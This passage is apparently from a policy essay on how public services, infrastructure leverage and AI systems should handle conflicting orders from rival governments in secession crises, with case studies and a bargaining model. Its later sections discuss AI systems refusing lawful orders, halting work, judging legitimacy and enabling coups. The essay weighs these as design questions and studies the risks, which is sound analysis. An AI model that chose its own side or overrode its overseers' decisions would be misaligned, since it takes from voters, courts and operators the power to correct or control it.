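| Pensions | Paying people already on the roll | Making payment depend on loyalty or a new citizenship |
| Civil records | Recording births, deaths and marriages | Recording which state a child belongs to |
| Courts | Divorces, debts and inheritance under existing law | Trials for disloyalty; rulings on which government is lawful |
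| Taxes | Calculating what people owe | Sending the money to one treasury |
| Voter rolls | Keeping the existing roll safe | Using it for a vote that one government has banned |
| Conscription | Nothing of substance | Any call-up |

Pension payments can stay out of the dispute for weeks or months, but probably not for years. A clerk can pay this month's pensions from money already in the account. Once that money runs out, one government must refill the account, and it can attach conditions.

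A state can accept the facts in a civil record without recognizing the authority that issued it. Ukraine treats birth certificates issued by the Russian authorities in Crimea as void. Since 2016, however, parents have been able to ask a Ukrainian court to confirm the birth under a fast procedure, using papers from the Crimean hospital as evidence. The child then gets a Ukrainian certificate. Ukrainian judges have cited the Namibia opinion in such cases.

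Courts are harder to keep neutral. The European judges could accept a divorce granted in Northern Cyprus years later without endorsing the north's government. But a judge hearing a case during the crisis must decide whose new laws count and which supreme court can overrule her. She can postpone that decision in a dispute over a fence, but not when a defendant says the police who arrested him had no authority.

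Voter rolls and population registers may contain identical data, so the danger lies in how people use them. A health service can use a list of adults by address to send vaccination letters, while a government can use the same list to organise a referendum or find men to conscript. Anyone drafting a continuity rule, for clerks or for an AI system, would have to specify what each record may be used for as well as which offices stay open.

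### Does routine service strengthen whoever is in charge?

Cyprus's government has long argued that people who use the north's courts and offices help entrench the occupation. The European Court of Human Rights answered that accepting those courts for the limited purpose of protecting residents does not legitimise the regime "in any way". That is defensible as a statement of law, but if officials obey whichever government seems to be functioning, running services reliably makes that government a little more secure, whatever a court rules about its legal title.

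The mail in 1861 is good evidence for the objection. It was many Americans' only regular contact with the federal government, according to The Journal of the Civil War Era. Lincoln kept it going partly to show that the Union still existed in the South, while Reagan, the Confederate postmaster general, did so because a breakdown would have been the first practical effect of secession on most households. The Confederacy probably benefited more. Washington paid for months of its citizens' mail, and the Confederacy then took over a trained workforce that already had the mailbags and keys.

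The two sides in Nicosia have treated their sewage jointly for more than four decades without recognising each other, and it is hard to find any political advantage that either has gained from the plant. Residents barely notice a sewer, and no official can disconnect one household for disloyalty. But whoever runs pensions, permits and electricity accounts can reward supporters and punish opponents. The risk of political advantage is therefore greatest where officials have discretion over individuals. In those cases, a fixed list of recipients would remove much of the risk without stopping the service.

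Stopping a service also affects the dispute, because it gives the local authorities a reason to build a replacement they control. Deliberate cut-offs, such as those in Tigray, Crimea and Transnistria, carry this risk.

The objection grows stronger over time. A rule that keeps services running for a few weeks mostly protects residents, but over decades it also helps whoever runs those services stay in control. In Catalonia in October 2017, continuity helped the Spanish government, because the staff who kept working soon answered to Spanish ministers. In Somaliland, it has helped the government in Hargeisa for 35 years.

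## Does central control of infrastructure weaken a region's bargaining position?

A region that relies on the central state for electricity, telephones or banking can lose them in a dispute, and both governments know this when they negotiate. Controlling a network may therefore give the central state bargaining power even if it never switches the network off.

How much a region gains from a deal with the central government depends on each government's fallback, meaning what it would have if the talks failed. A government that would manage reasonably well without a deal can hold out for better terms. In the simplest version of a model by the mathematician John Nash, each side gets the value of its fallback plus half of whatever the deal adds.

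Suppose that staying together on agreed terms is worth 100 to the two governments combined. Without a deal, the region would get 40 and the central state 30, or 70 in all. The deal therefore adds 30. If they split that gain evenly, each side gets 15 more than it would without a deal, which leaves the region with 55 and the central state with 45.

In this case, the central state can shut down the region's grid from the capital. If the talks fail and it does so, the region gets only 10. The central state also loses something, perhaps through unpaid bills and lost trade, and gets 25. The region now settles for 42.5, even though the power has stayed on.

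| Situation | Region's fallback | Central state's fallback | Region settles for | Central state settles for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shut-off | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Remote shut-off | 10 | 25 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| Remote shut-off, with a local backup | 30 | 25 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

The region's share is (100 + R − C)/2, where R is the region's fallback and C is the central state's, so only the difference between them matters. The shut-off lowers the region's fallback by 30 and the central state's by 5, which reduces the region's share by half the difference, or 12.5. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) derives the same rule for a trade crisis between two countries.

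In the last row, the region has a local power station that would leave it with 30 after a shut-off. The station raises the region's settlement by 10 even if it never runs, so the region should be willing to pay up to 10 for it. If the backup left the region with 35 instead, each side would lose 5 from a shut-off, and the central state would gain nothing by threatening one.

### When would nobody believe the threat?

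In this example, once talks have failed, the central state gets 30 if it doesn't use the switch and 25 if it does, so it would lose 5 by carrying out its threat. A region that expects the central state to recognize this can ignore the threat and hold out for 55.

Nash's 1953 work on threats avoids the problem by assuming that each side commits beforehand to what it will do if the talks fail. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows that bargaining under such threats can leave someone worse off than if everyone had followed their own interests without a bargain. For example, if the shut-off left the region with 0, it would settle for 37.5, less than the 40 it would have had with no deal and no shut-off.

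A region is therefore more likely to believe the threat if the central state has another reason to carry it out, such as being at war with the region or wanting to deter other regions from leaving. The threat is weaker if the same lines supply the central state's own cities, or if the region can retaliate, as Slovenia did in 1991 when it cut the power to federal barracks. A government that insists the region's residents are its own citizens will also find it hard to justify cutting off power to their hospitals.

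Public opinion also affects a region's bargaining position. The trade model in *Tradeable Import Certificates* includes a norm against giving in to coercion. If the norm is strong, supplies can fall a long way before the shortage puts any pressure on political leaders.

The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody can reliably measure how much either government values sovereignty. Researchers can still study real infrastructure cut-offs to see whether regions gave way and how long the pressure lasted.

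### Tigray's two years without telephones

Woertz (2024) includes cutting payments and electricity among the measures short of a full blockade that states use against secession. Ethiopia's federal government also blockaded Tigray. The region's leaders had not declared independence, but they had held a regional election in September 2020 that the federal government called unlawful. In October, the upper house of the federal parliament voted to send budget money to local councils instead of the regional government.

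War began in early November in Tigray, a region of more than five million people. According to the Internet Society, the government started restricting telephone and internet services on 4 November, hours after Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed declared a state of emergency. Gebreslassie, Kidanu and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Communication Blockade during the Tigray Siege* how banks also shut because they depended on the same networks.

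The power cuts were less clearly deliberate. Quartz's *Power is back in Tigray after 22 months* dates the blackout in Mekelle, the regional capital, to February 2021, when fighting damaged a high-voltage line. Officials also blamed Tigrayan forces for damage to the telephone network. By January 2023, the state telecoms company said it had repaired 981 of 1,800 kilometres of broken fibre. But critics said the government was using the connection as a bargaining chip.

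War damage and a deliberate federal cutoff probably both contributed to Tigray's blackout. Telephones worked again in Mekelle within weeks of federal troops taking the city in November 2020, and went dead when the troops left the following June. Damaged cables alone wouldn't produce that pattern. The ceasefire of 2 November 2022 required Tigray's forces to disarm and the government to restore services. Later that month, an Ethiopian minister said, "There is no timeline" (Africanews' *Ethiopia offers no date for end to blackout in Tigray region* (2022)). Power returned to Mekelle on 6 December, and the country's largest bank resumed business in the region that month, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia's largest bank resumes financial operations in Tigray* (2022).

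The federal government could therefore offer to restore services in exchange for disarmament. But the blackout did not bring a quick settlement. Tigray's forces fought for two years without a normal telephone network, and in 2021 they recaptured Mekelle and advanced far towards Addis Ababa. They signed after losing ground to Ethiopian and Eritrean troops in the autumn of 2022, which explains the timing better than the blackout does.

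### Crimea's water and electricity

Before 2014, a canal from the Dnieper carried about 85 percent of Crimea's fresh water, and mainland Ukraine supplied most of its electricity. Ukraine closed the canal in April 2014, weeks after Russia annexed Crimea. Farms had used most of the water, and the irrigated area fell from about 130,000 hectares in 2013 to 14,000 in 2017.

After Russia annexed Crimea, Kyiv went on selling it electricity. In November 2015, saboteurs blew up pylons in southern Ukraine, leaving nearly two million people in Crimea without mains power, and activists kept repair crews away. Kyiv then offered a new supply contract that described Crimea as part of Ukraine. In a telephone poll commissioned by the Kremlin, about 93 percent of Crimean respondents rejected those terms, even though refusing them meant more power cuts. A Kremlin poll in annexed territory is weak evidence of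 what people privately thought. But Russia refused the contract, which suggests it thought giving in would do it more harm than the blackouts.

Russia also had another way to supply Crimea with electricity. It opened the first undersea power cable to the peninsula in December 2015, within two weeks of the sabotage, and finished the link the following May, which ended Ukraine's leverage over electricity after about six months. Russia later built two power stations there.

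Ukraine's leverage over Crimea's water lasted almost eight years because Russia could not replace the river water. During a drought in 2020, the authorities rationed water in Simferopol. Ukraine still got no political concession for reopening the canal, and in February 2022 Russian troops seized it and blew up the dam blocking it. The shortage was at most one of Russia's reasons for invading, but the central state's leverage is limited if the region's patron can seize the infrastructure by force.

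### Transnistria had the power station

In Moldova, the central state bought electricity from the breakaway region. Soviet planners had built the country's largest power plant at Cuciurgan, in territory that Transnistria's authorities have held since the war of 1992. For years, the plant supplied most of the electricity used in the rest of Moldova, so the government in Chisinau risked blackouts if it pushed Transnistria too hard.

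The plant ran on gas that Transnistria did not pay for. According to *Moldova and Separatist Transnistria Facing Severe Energy Crisis* (Pieńkowski, 2025), Russia's Gazprom sent the region two billion cubic metres a year and, instead of demanding payment, added the cost to a debt that had reached about $11.1 billion. Transnistria's authorities resold nearly all of the gas to the power station, a steel mill and a cement works, which brought the region's budget $500–700 million a year.

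Gas stopped reaching Transnistria on 1 January 2025, after Ukraine let its transit contract with Gazprom expire and Gazprom refused to use another route, citing a Moldovan debt of $709 million. Moldova put the debt at $8.6 million, The Moscow Times reported. Transnistria's gas-fired heating plants shut down, leaving homes, schools and hospitals without heat or hot water, and its power station switched to coal, with enough in stock for about 50 days (OSW (2025)). The station also stopped supplying the rest of Moldova, which kept its power on by importing electricity from Romania. Prices there were expected almost to double, according to The Moscow Times' *Breakaway Transnistria Warns of Electricity Collapse* (2025).

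Controlling the power station was worth little to Transnistria without fuel, while Moldova had found an expensive but workable backup. Under the equal-split model, Chisinau should have been able to demand a great deal. It offered to help the region buy gas elsewhere, but Transnistria refused and said it was still waiting for Gazprom (Meduza's *Russian gas cutoff leaves thousands without heat and power* (2025)). In February, Transnistria also turned down €60 million in conditional EU aid and bought gas through a Hungarian trader with Russian financing.

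Moldova ended most of its dependence on the plant but did not regain Transnistria. Russia largely determined how badly both Crimea and Transnistria would fare without a deal, and a two-player model omits Russia. The model probably fits regions without an outside patron better, such as Tigray or Catalonia.

### Spain's decree against a "digital republic"

Spain used an emergency decree to try to stop Catalonia from building a digital fallback. In October 2019, after the Supreme Court sentenced the Catalan leaders, an anonymous group called Tsunami Democràtic used the internet to organise mass protests. The Catalan government was meanwhile planning Identicat, which it called a "sovereign digital identity". Pedro Sánchez, the acting prime minister, said "There will be no independence offline or online" (Catalan News, *Spain takes the fight against independence online*, 2019). His cabinet approved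 the decree on 31 October, the day before an election campaign began (ElNacional.cat).

The text, BOE's *Real Decreto-ley 14/2019* (2019), combined limits on regional systems with new powers for Madrid:

- The national identity card became the only document sufficient by itself to prove who someone is. Regions needed Madrid's permission for new online identification systems based on shared keys or similar methods, and three months without an answer counted as a refusal.
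- No administration could identify people through blockchain-type systems until Spain had regulated them. Any such system would then need the central state as an intermediary.
- Electoral rolls, population registers, tax data and health service data had to stay on servers in the EU.
- The government could temporarily take over any electronic network or service in exceptional cases affecting public order, public security or national security.

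The takeover power was far more important to Madrid than the server rule, since a server in Germany is also beyond the reach of Spanish police. EUobserver's *Spain passes law to kill off 'online' Catalan republic* stressed that the government could use the takeover power without a court warrant. Critics called the decree the "digital 155", after the constitutional article on direct rule.

In February 2023 the Constitutional Court decided the Catalan government's challenge to the decree in *Sentencia 10/2023*. The judges accepted that the decree was urgent because parliament had been dissolved and a caretaker government could not introduce bills. They thought the central government could have explained the emergency better. They held that the identity-card rule let regions run their own login systems as long as they did not create a rival card. They upheld the blockchain ban as a provisional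 rule within the state's powers over administrative procedure. The complaint about servers relied on EU data law, which the court said other courts must apply.

The judges did not rule on the takeover power or the permission requirement, because parliament had replaced both in 2022. Regions now only have to notify Madrid of a new identification system, and Madrid has two months to challenge it in court. Parliament also removed "public order" as a ground for takeovers. The government must inform a court within 24 hours, and that court then has 48 hours to decide whether the takeover respects fundamental rights. The judges followed their February ruling when they decided the Basque government's challenge in *Sentencia 36/2023* (2023) and the Catalan parliament's in *Sentencia 60/2023* (2023).

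Catalonia lost on every point that the judges decided in February, but it gained more from the 2022 law. That law exempts networks that an administration runs entirely for its own use, so Catalonia may keep an internal network that the takeover power does not cover. Direct rule could still extend to that network, as it did to the region's computing centre in 2017.

### What changes when software runs the network?

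The Civil Guard had to send officers into that computing centre in 2017 to shut down the voting software. When a cut-off needs people on the spot, they can refuse or delay, and that possibility strengthens the region's position even if nobody refuses. If, in the example, there is a 50 percent chance that local engineers would ignore the shut-off order, the region's expected fallback is 25 and the central state's is 27.5, so the region settles for 48.75. If the central state replaces the engineers with software that carries out the capital's orders, the region's settlement drops to 42.5.

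Software can also make a cut-off more selective. Many smart meters contain a switch that the utility can open remotely, so a government could disconnect a regional ministry and spare the hospital next door. This would make the threat more credible, because the central state would lose less by carrying it out. If a selective cut-off did the same damage to the region but none to the central state, the region in the example would settle for only 40.

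Governments can already use databases to cut people off from work and services without AI. In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration listed more than 6,000 living immigrants in its records of the dead, which threatened their access to legal work, benefits and bank accounts. According to press reports, the agency removed a senior technology official who had objected. A central office could do the same to a region's officials without involving the clerks who deal with them in person.

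Hosting a system locally does not help a region much if a supplier elsewhere must keep updating it. In 2025 Oslo's public transport company, Ruter, tested a Chinese-made electric bus and found that the manufacturer could reach its battery and power controls to install updates, and so could in theory stop the bus. Without updates, a region's system would usually keep working for a while, then become steadily less secure. The company that controls access may answer to neither government, as with Starlink in Ukraine.

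AI has not yet replaced many of the people who might refuse orders. The grid tools that Wilden and Larson described in 2026 mostly support human staff, as do AI tools in public administration. In a British trial reported in June 2025, 20,000 civil servants used an AI assistant for tasks such as drafting and summarising, and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. So the idea that local staff will lose the power to refuse is still mostly a prediction. But the remote switches already exist, and a government could connect an AI system to them long before it had replaced all the engineers.

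### Is a stronger region always better?

Local control helps regional governments. The Kurdistan Region could not prevent Baghdad's flight ban in 2017, but it had its own payroll and customs staff, and its government survived. A region with its own servers and power stations would be harder to coerce for the same reason.

Giving a region its own backup infrastructure adds cost, since one shared grid is usually cheaper than two that can each operate alone. The region would build some of these backups only to improve its bargaining terms. *Political Bargaining in a Federation* argues that the option to secede can distort regions' choices in this way and leave the whole federation worse off.

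A stronger regional government may also use its power against people inside the region. The European Court of Human Rights recorded in *Catan and Others* (2012) that in July 2004 Transnistria's authorities cut off water and electricity to a school in Bender that taught Romanian in the Latin alphabet. Moldova could not reconnect the school, because those authorities controlled the supply.

Central control has sometimes protected minorities within a region. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower put the entire force under federal command with one order. The Union's blockade of the Confederacy was much harsher, and Woertz notes that it contributed to food shortages and bread riots in Southern cities. But about 3.5 million of the Confederacy's nine million people were enslaved,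 and it was not in their interest for the Confederate governments to have a stronger bargaining position.

Eisenhower's order and a remote shut-off are both forms of central control, but only the order helped the students. Cutting off all of Transnistria's electricity would also have cut power to the school in Bender. To protect the school, Moldova would have needed the power to keep one building connected against the wishes of the local authorities. A central state can have that power without being able to shut down the region's grid.

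## Whose orders should an AI system follow?

Designers can choose among at least six rules for an AI system that receives conflicting orders from two governments. The system can obey its operator, obey the law as a proper court would apply it, obey whoever has effective control, judge which government is legitimate, apply the continuity rule, or stop working.

Obeying the operator is the simplest rule, and the one most buyers expect. A ministry answers to voters and courts for how it uses its software, so if the software does what the ministry tells it, people know whom to blame. Such a system also takes no power for itself. But the rule works only while everyone agrees who the operator is. In the electricity and benefits example, the regional government licenses the system, the central state hosts it and a foreign firm updates it, so the rule doesn't determine whom the system should obey.

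A system that obeys the law can refuse unlawful orders from either government, and it leaves the hardest question to judges, who normally hear both sides and give reasons. The court must have had jurisdiction over the region before the crisis and still be able to rule freely. In September 2017, a Catalan official following this rule would have had an answer within a day, when Spain's Constitutional Court suspended the referendum law.

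An AI system that obeys whoever has effective control will be working with the people who guard the substations and pay the repair crews. If it took orders from a distant ministry while another government's police occupied the control room, it might send engineers to lines they couldn't reach. But the rule is circular, because a system that carries out most of a region's orders largely determines who has effective control.

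An AI system that doesn't judge legitimacy can't refuse to serve a lawful government on the grounds that it is unjust. People who sheltered escaped slaves broke a US federal law, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, and hardly anyone now thinks they should have obeyed it.

Under the continuity rule, the system keeps routine services running and refuses orders that would decide the dispute. This gives negotiators some time while residents continue to receive electricity and pensions. Southern postmasters worked roughly this way until the end of May 1861. Designers would still have to specify which orders are routine, and some orders only look routine.

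An AI system could stop work when two governments give it conflicting orders, much as an official might respectably abstain instead of serving a government she doubts. Stopping is easy to verify, and it is clearly right if the system's job is drawing up conscription lists. It is close to the worst choice for a system that runs a power grid, because if nothing matches supply to demand, protective equipment starts to disconnect power stations and the region can go dark. Stopping also rewards sabotage, since either government could shut the system down by contradicting the other.

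### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025), gives the most developed version of the legal rule. It proposes that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. An agent in government would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, no matter who ordered it to. The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". Earlier writers mostly expected programmers to translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think that is no longer necessary, because models can now read statutes and cases directly, and future agents could keep track of changes in the law and consult a lawyer on hard cases.

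They are less certain how an agent should decide what an unclear law requires. An agent that relies on its own reading may reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would probably rule, which ties its decisions to a human authority. But the agent must not conclude that an act is lawful because it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or talk the president into a pardon. US federal judges face a similar task when they apply state law and have to predict how the state's highest court would rule. They can study that court's reasoning, but it would be improper to base the prediction on a judge's willingness to take bribes.

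O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many rules binding a government's executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court, which leaves little for an agent to predict. They also worry that if one judge could change how every law-following agent behaved, governments would put that judge under great pressure. They suggest using a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country. In a secession crisis, however, the two sides disagree about which territory belongs to the country. A random panel from all of Spain would contain few Catalan judges, and a separatist government would say it represented Madrid.

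Predicting a court's ruling also assumes that everyone accepts the same court. At the end of October 2017, Spain's Constitutional Court would certainly have held the Catalan republic void, and a supreme court of the republic, if one had existed, would presumably have held direct rule void. The article also leaves open whether an agent in the US government could refuse to follow an interpretation of the law that the president had made binding on the executive branch. A national minister who takes over a region under direct rule may well claim a similar power over the region's software.

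### Three ways to read an ambiguous rule

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study published by the research group Forethought, find a danger in each obvious way of reading an ambiguous rule:

- **Follow the author's intent.** This gives the author too much power, because the author may have intentions that nobody else could find in the text.
- **Predict what a court or committee would decide.** If powerful AI systems deferred to it completely, the committee could stage a coup. Human officials do not defer that far. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive, the army would probably ignore it.
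- **Let the system read the text for itself.** Someone may then find a loophole that the drafters missed, and the system may act on it.

They think it more promising to predict what the committee would say if its members were sane and acting in good faith, but admit that this is less well defined.

A secession crisis could easily produce all of these failures. Suppose the contract for the grid system requires it to follow "the elected government", and two elected governments claim authority over the region. The ministry that drafted the clause will say it meant itself, and the constitutional court will probably favour the capital, but the literal wording fits both governments.

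Davidson and colleagues' firmest advice is to devote a great deal of effort and computing power to finding awkward cases beforehand, including absurd ones, and then to test both the rules and the models on them. One plausible case is two ministers with valid passwords giving conflicting orders.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes closest to a published test of legitimacy. When someone uses or seeks power, Anthropic asks Claude to consider process, accountability and transparency. Process concerns whether they gain it by methods widely recognised as fair, such as winning an election, or by fraud, coercion or getting round constitutional limits. Accountability concerns whether courts, elections and a free press can still check it, and transparency concerns whether they act openly or rely on concealment.

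These tests work well on Crimea, where soldiers without insignia seized the parliament before its members voted. They settle much less in Catalonia, where the Spanish and Catalan governments had both won elections, still faced voters and courts, and announced most of what they were doing. The Catalan parliament defied a court order, which counts against its process, but its supporters would answer that the constitution left them no fair process. Secessionists in the American South acted openly and answered to an electorate, but more than a third of the Confederacy's people were enslaved and had no vote. The accountability test therefore gives the right result there only if we ask to whom a government is accountable.

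Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgment in Claude rather than give it strict rules. It makes exceptions where mistakes would be very harmful, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. A secession crisis meets all three conditions, so by Anthropic's own reasoning it is a good candidate for a fixed rule.

The constitution's guidance on oversight is harder to apply. Claude should not undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop an action. Anthropic says this doesn't mean blind obedience. But each government in the example would say that it had sanctioned its own officials, and an order to stop running a grid can be used as a weapon. The constitution is also written for Anthropic's general-access models, and a grid controller could well be one of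 the specialised models that do not fully fit it.

OpenAI relies more on ranking. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), the document's own root rules come first, then OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from developers (the customers who build products on its models), then instructions from users. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. That is sensible when a customer changes her mind, but if two rival ministers both have developer accounts, the most recent instruction prevails, which gives each minister a reason to keep sending new ones.

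Some other provisions would slow such a contest down. The model should ask for confirmation when an instruction's source is unclear, and should prefer reversible actions. If two root rules conflict, it should default to inaction. It must operate within "applicable" law, which may depend on where the developer and the user are, but the two governments disagree about which law applies there. OpenAI bars the model from making itself an enforcer of the law, so the model may refuse an unlawful order but may not set out to restore the constitution.

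The 2025 text also requires a time limit on every grant of autonomy, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new grant. This is a good precaution for most office tasks, but if a grid controller's limit expired during a secession crisis, the two governments would have to agree before the evening peak on who could renew it.

OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 and August 2026 changes mainly concerned teenagers, unsupported premises and the limits of what models can do. The latest version is dated 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models increasingly need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026)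 lists new guidance on context, oversight and human agency.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command essentially unchanged, so the rival ministers would presumably still compete to give the last instruction. Users can now explicitly set aside the rule on limiting side effects, which could matter in a crisis. It was previously a root rule, which nobody could override. OpenAI also added a section asking the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown.

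OpenAI's announcements of these revisions don't mention secession or rival governments, and Anthropic's three tests contain no rule for them. Both companies have written mostly for situations where it is clear who is in charge, or where someone is plainly trying to seize power.

### How do models behave in tests?

In *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2024), Li, Haider and Callison-Burch tested part of this problem by asking language models who owned each of 251 disputed territories, using multiple-choice questions in the claimants' own languages. The models often named different owners in different languages, and changing the prompt shifted their answers further. Those models are now old, and answering a quiz is very different from running a power grid. Still, many seceding regions are bilingual, and neither government would want the language of an order to affect which government an AI system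 obeys.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave six models conflicting instructions, some about matters as simple as formatting. The models did not reliably follow the higher-ranking instruction. Wording that appealed to authority or expertise influenced them more than the official ranking did, which suggests that a model could give an order more weight merely because it sounds as if it came from a minister.

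*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, which includes rules on conflicting instructions. A good result would show that a model respects the Spec's ranking of whose instructions take priority, but it would show little about conflicts between two governments at the same rank, where following the Spec faithfully means obeying the most recent message.

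A more direct test would give a model the two ministers' orders from the electricity example, then swap the governments' names, the languages and the sequence in which the orders arrive. A model that applies the continuity rule should refuse both orders every time.

### The rules in four crises

The table supposes that an AI system had been running each region's administration at the time.

| Rule | Catalonia, 2017 | The South, 1861 | Crimea, 2014 | Scotland, 2014 |
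|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the operator | Helps with the banned vote; unclear after 27 October | Serves the secessionist states | Serves Aksyonov's government | Each system serves its own ministers |
| Obey a proper court | Refuses to help with the vote; accepts direct rule | Stays with the Union; enforces slavery | Stays with Kyiv | Helps run the agreed vote |
| Obey effective control | Serves the region, then Madrid | Serves the Confederacy until Union troops arrive | Serves Russia within weeks | No conflict |
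| Judge legitimacy | No clear answer | Refuses the Confederacy | Refuses the occupiers | Accepts either result |
| Continuity rule | Pays salaries; releases no voter roll | Delivers mail; keeps arsenals locked | Keeps water running, which helps Russia settle in | Runs services and the agreed vote |
| Stop working | Disrupts the vote and the hospitals | Keeps arsenals locked; stops the mail | Denies Russia an administration, at residents' expense | Harms residents for no reason |

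Scotland hardly distinguishes the rules. When both governments accept the same law, almost anything works except stopping.

Crimea is a strong argument against having an AI system obey whoever has effective control, because a foreign army could then acquire a working administration just by arriving. It also shows a weakness in the continuity rule, since smooth services would have made the annexation easier. When a foreign army backs one of the governments, the system should therefore do less than usual. It should keep water, power and hospitals running and pay existing pensions, but take on no new tasks for the occupier.

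The law was right about Southern secession, but for reasons that had little to do with slavery. In 1857, the Supreme Court had held that Black Americans could not be citizens. An AI system that judged legitimacy would have done better only if its makers thought about slavery as people do today. A system trained on Charleston's newspapers of 1860 could have judged Southern secession legitimate with equal confidence.

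The legal rule and the continuity rule differ most sharply in the case of Catalonia. The law was clear, and a system that followed it would have become one of Madrid's most useful tools against a large and mostly peaceful movement. A system that followed the continuity rule would have stayed largely out of the dispute, but it would have had to refuse some lawful orders.

No single rule does well in all four cases, but a combination seems defensible. The continuity rule should be the default. The law should limit what either government can make the system do, and the system should refuse a short list of acts, such as persecuting people for their politics, even if they are lawful. An order that would transfer control should require either the consent of both governments or an actual ruling from a proper court.

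Predicting court rulings has a smaller role here than in law-following AI. An AI system can refuse an action because it predicts a court would forbid it, but it should not transfer control just because it predicts a court would approve. A wrongful refusal delays the rightful government by some days, whereas a government that wrongly loses the grid and the benefit rolls may never get them back.

### Five orders in the electricity and benefits example

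Suppose the region has declared independence and the capital has announced direct rule, but no court has ruled yet and no foreign troops are present. The system receives five kinds of order. It should log each order, its response and its reasons where both governments can read them.

The system should pay pensions, in the usual amounts, to everyone who was on the roll before the declaration. It should refuse orders from the region to drop pensioners who decline a new citizenship, and orders from the capital to suspend payments as a form of pressure. It should also tell both governments at the same time how many days of payments the account can still cover.

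**An order to redirect taxes.** The system withholds income tax from pensions, and the region orders it to send the money to a new regional treasury. The system should keep using the old account. This favours the central state, which gets the money, but sending it to neither government would favour the region by depriving the capital of revenue. Although no option is neutral, both governments were using the old account the day before, and the system can keep a running total so that negotiators can divide the money later.

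If either government orders the system to lock out the other, the system should refuse and freeze everyone's permissions as they were before the declaration. Engineers and benefits staff can then keep working, but neither government can add administrators, delete records or install software alone. The freeze must also cover the foreign firm, except for urgent security fixes that both governments can inspect. Otherwise, a government whose order was refused could pressure the firm to change the system.

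If a proper court puts the capital's administrator in charge, the system should accept her but let regional officials keep reading the records so they can challenge her actions. Under this rule, Spain's government would have needed a court order in October 2017 as well as the Senate vote. This would have burdened a government that was acting lawfully, though perhaps only briefly, given how fast the Constitutional Court had moved in September.

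Grid operators sometimes have good reason to cut power to a district, because rotating cuts can prevent a general collapse when demand exceeds supply. An AI system should make these cuts only after its own measurements confirm the shortage, and it should follow the schedule that existed before the crisis, which spares hospitals. It should refuse to black out a district because of whom the people there support, whatever law the minister cites. Raz's point about dangerous and immoral orders applies to that order.

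This refusal would also protect soldiers. A system with this rule would not have helped Slovenia cut off the federal barracks in 1991. An exception for barracks might be fair to a weaker side, but each government would then claim that the places it wanted to black out were military.

Either government might ask the system for a list of voters, since benefit and electricity records together would make a fairly complete list of the region's adults. The region might want it for another referendum, and the capital might want it to find people who had helped with the last one. The system should give it to neither, because a list can't be recalled once someone has copied it. OpenAI rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, which covers the worst uses of such a list but not an ordinary vote. The system could release the list to an election authority that both governments accept,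 or for an election that a proper court has approved. In Catalonia, refusing both sides would have hurt the separatists more, because they needed a voter roll to hold their referendum and Madrid didn't need one to oppose it.

### Objections and replies

Any rule that relies on courts fails if someone captures them or if they disappear. South Carolina's federal district judge, Andrew Magrath, resigned the day after Lincoln's election in November 1860, so the state had no federal district judge when it seceded. An AI system can look for signs that a court is still legitimate, such as whether its judges took office under the old rules and whether both governments could argue their case. Interpreting those signs requires a little of the judgment about legitimacy that the rule was meant to avoid. But that judgment has smaller consequences here, because a system that concludes a court is no longer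 legitimate doesn't change sides. It keeps paying pensions and refusing orders that would transfer control.

Catalan separatists could object that Spain's Constitutional Court passed those tests but was still the central state's court. The objection has some force, since no court is independent of both claims to authority. The best available answer is that the Catalan government had long brought its own cases to that court, and did so again to challenge the digital decree of 2019.

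Legality can also favour an unjust central state. Serbian law allowed Belgrade to dismiss Albanian teachers in Kosovo. A system with a list of forbidden acts could have refused to help dismiss them, if its designers had defined persecution broadly enough. The combined rule would protect a region with a just cause from some of the worst orders, but would not help it become independent. On Buchanan's remedial theory that is too little, because a people in Kosovo's position may have a right to secede. Designers who want the system to give more help would need it to tell Kosovo from Catalonia, and well-informed people still disagree about whether Catalonia has such a right.

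The continuity rule favours the status quo, as the tax example shows, and this becomes a stronger objection the longer a dispute lasts. The rule should therefore apply only for weeks or months, with an end date chosen by someone other than the AI system.

Another objection is that an AI system that judges legitimacy is itself taking power. The October 2026 Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz reproduces, warns that a model which privately decides what future society should choose "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". Supporters of the legitimacy rule can reply that every alternative also involves judgment. A system that refuses both ministers has made a political choice that will leave somebody worse off. Anthropic similarly says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

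That reply is correct, but it treats the power to refuse orders and the power to choose a government as the same. A system that can only refuse has a veto over a few kinds of order, and the two governments can end that veto by agreeing with each other. A system that decides which government is rightful and then carries out all of that government's orders has chosen who rules the region. Voters, judges and negotiators are supposed to make that choice, and even if the system were very wise, they would have no obvious way to appeal its decision.

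Using identical copies of one AI model makes all of these problems worse. US Army officers split between rival governments in 1861, as Ukraine's forces in Crimea did in 2014, so each government had some of them on its side. Copies of one model would probably all side with the same government.

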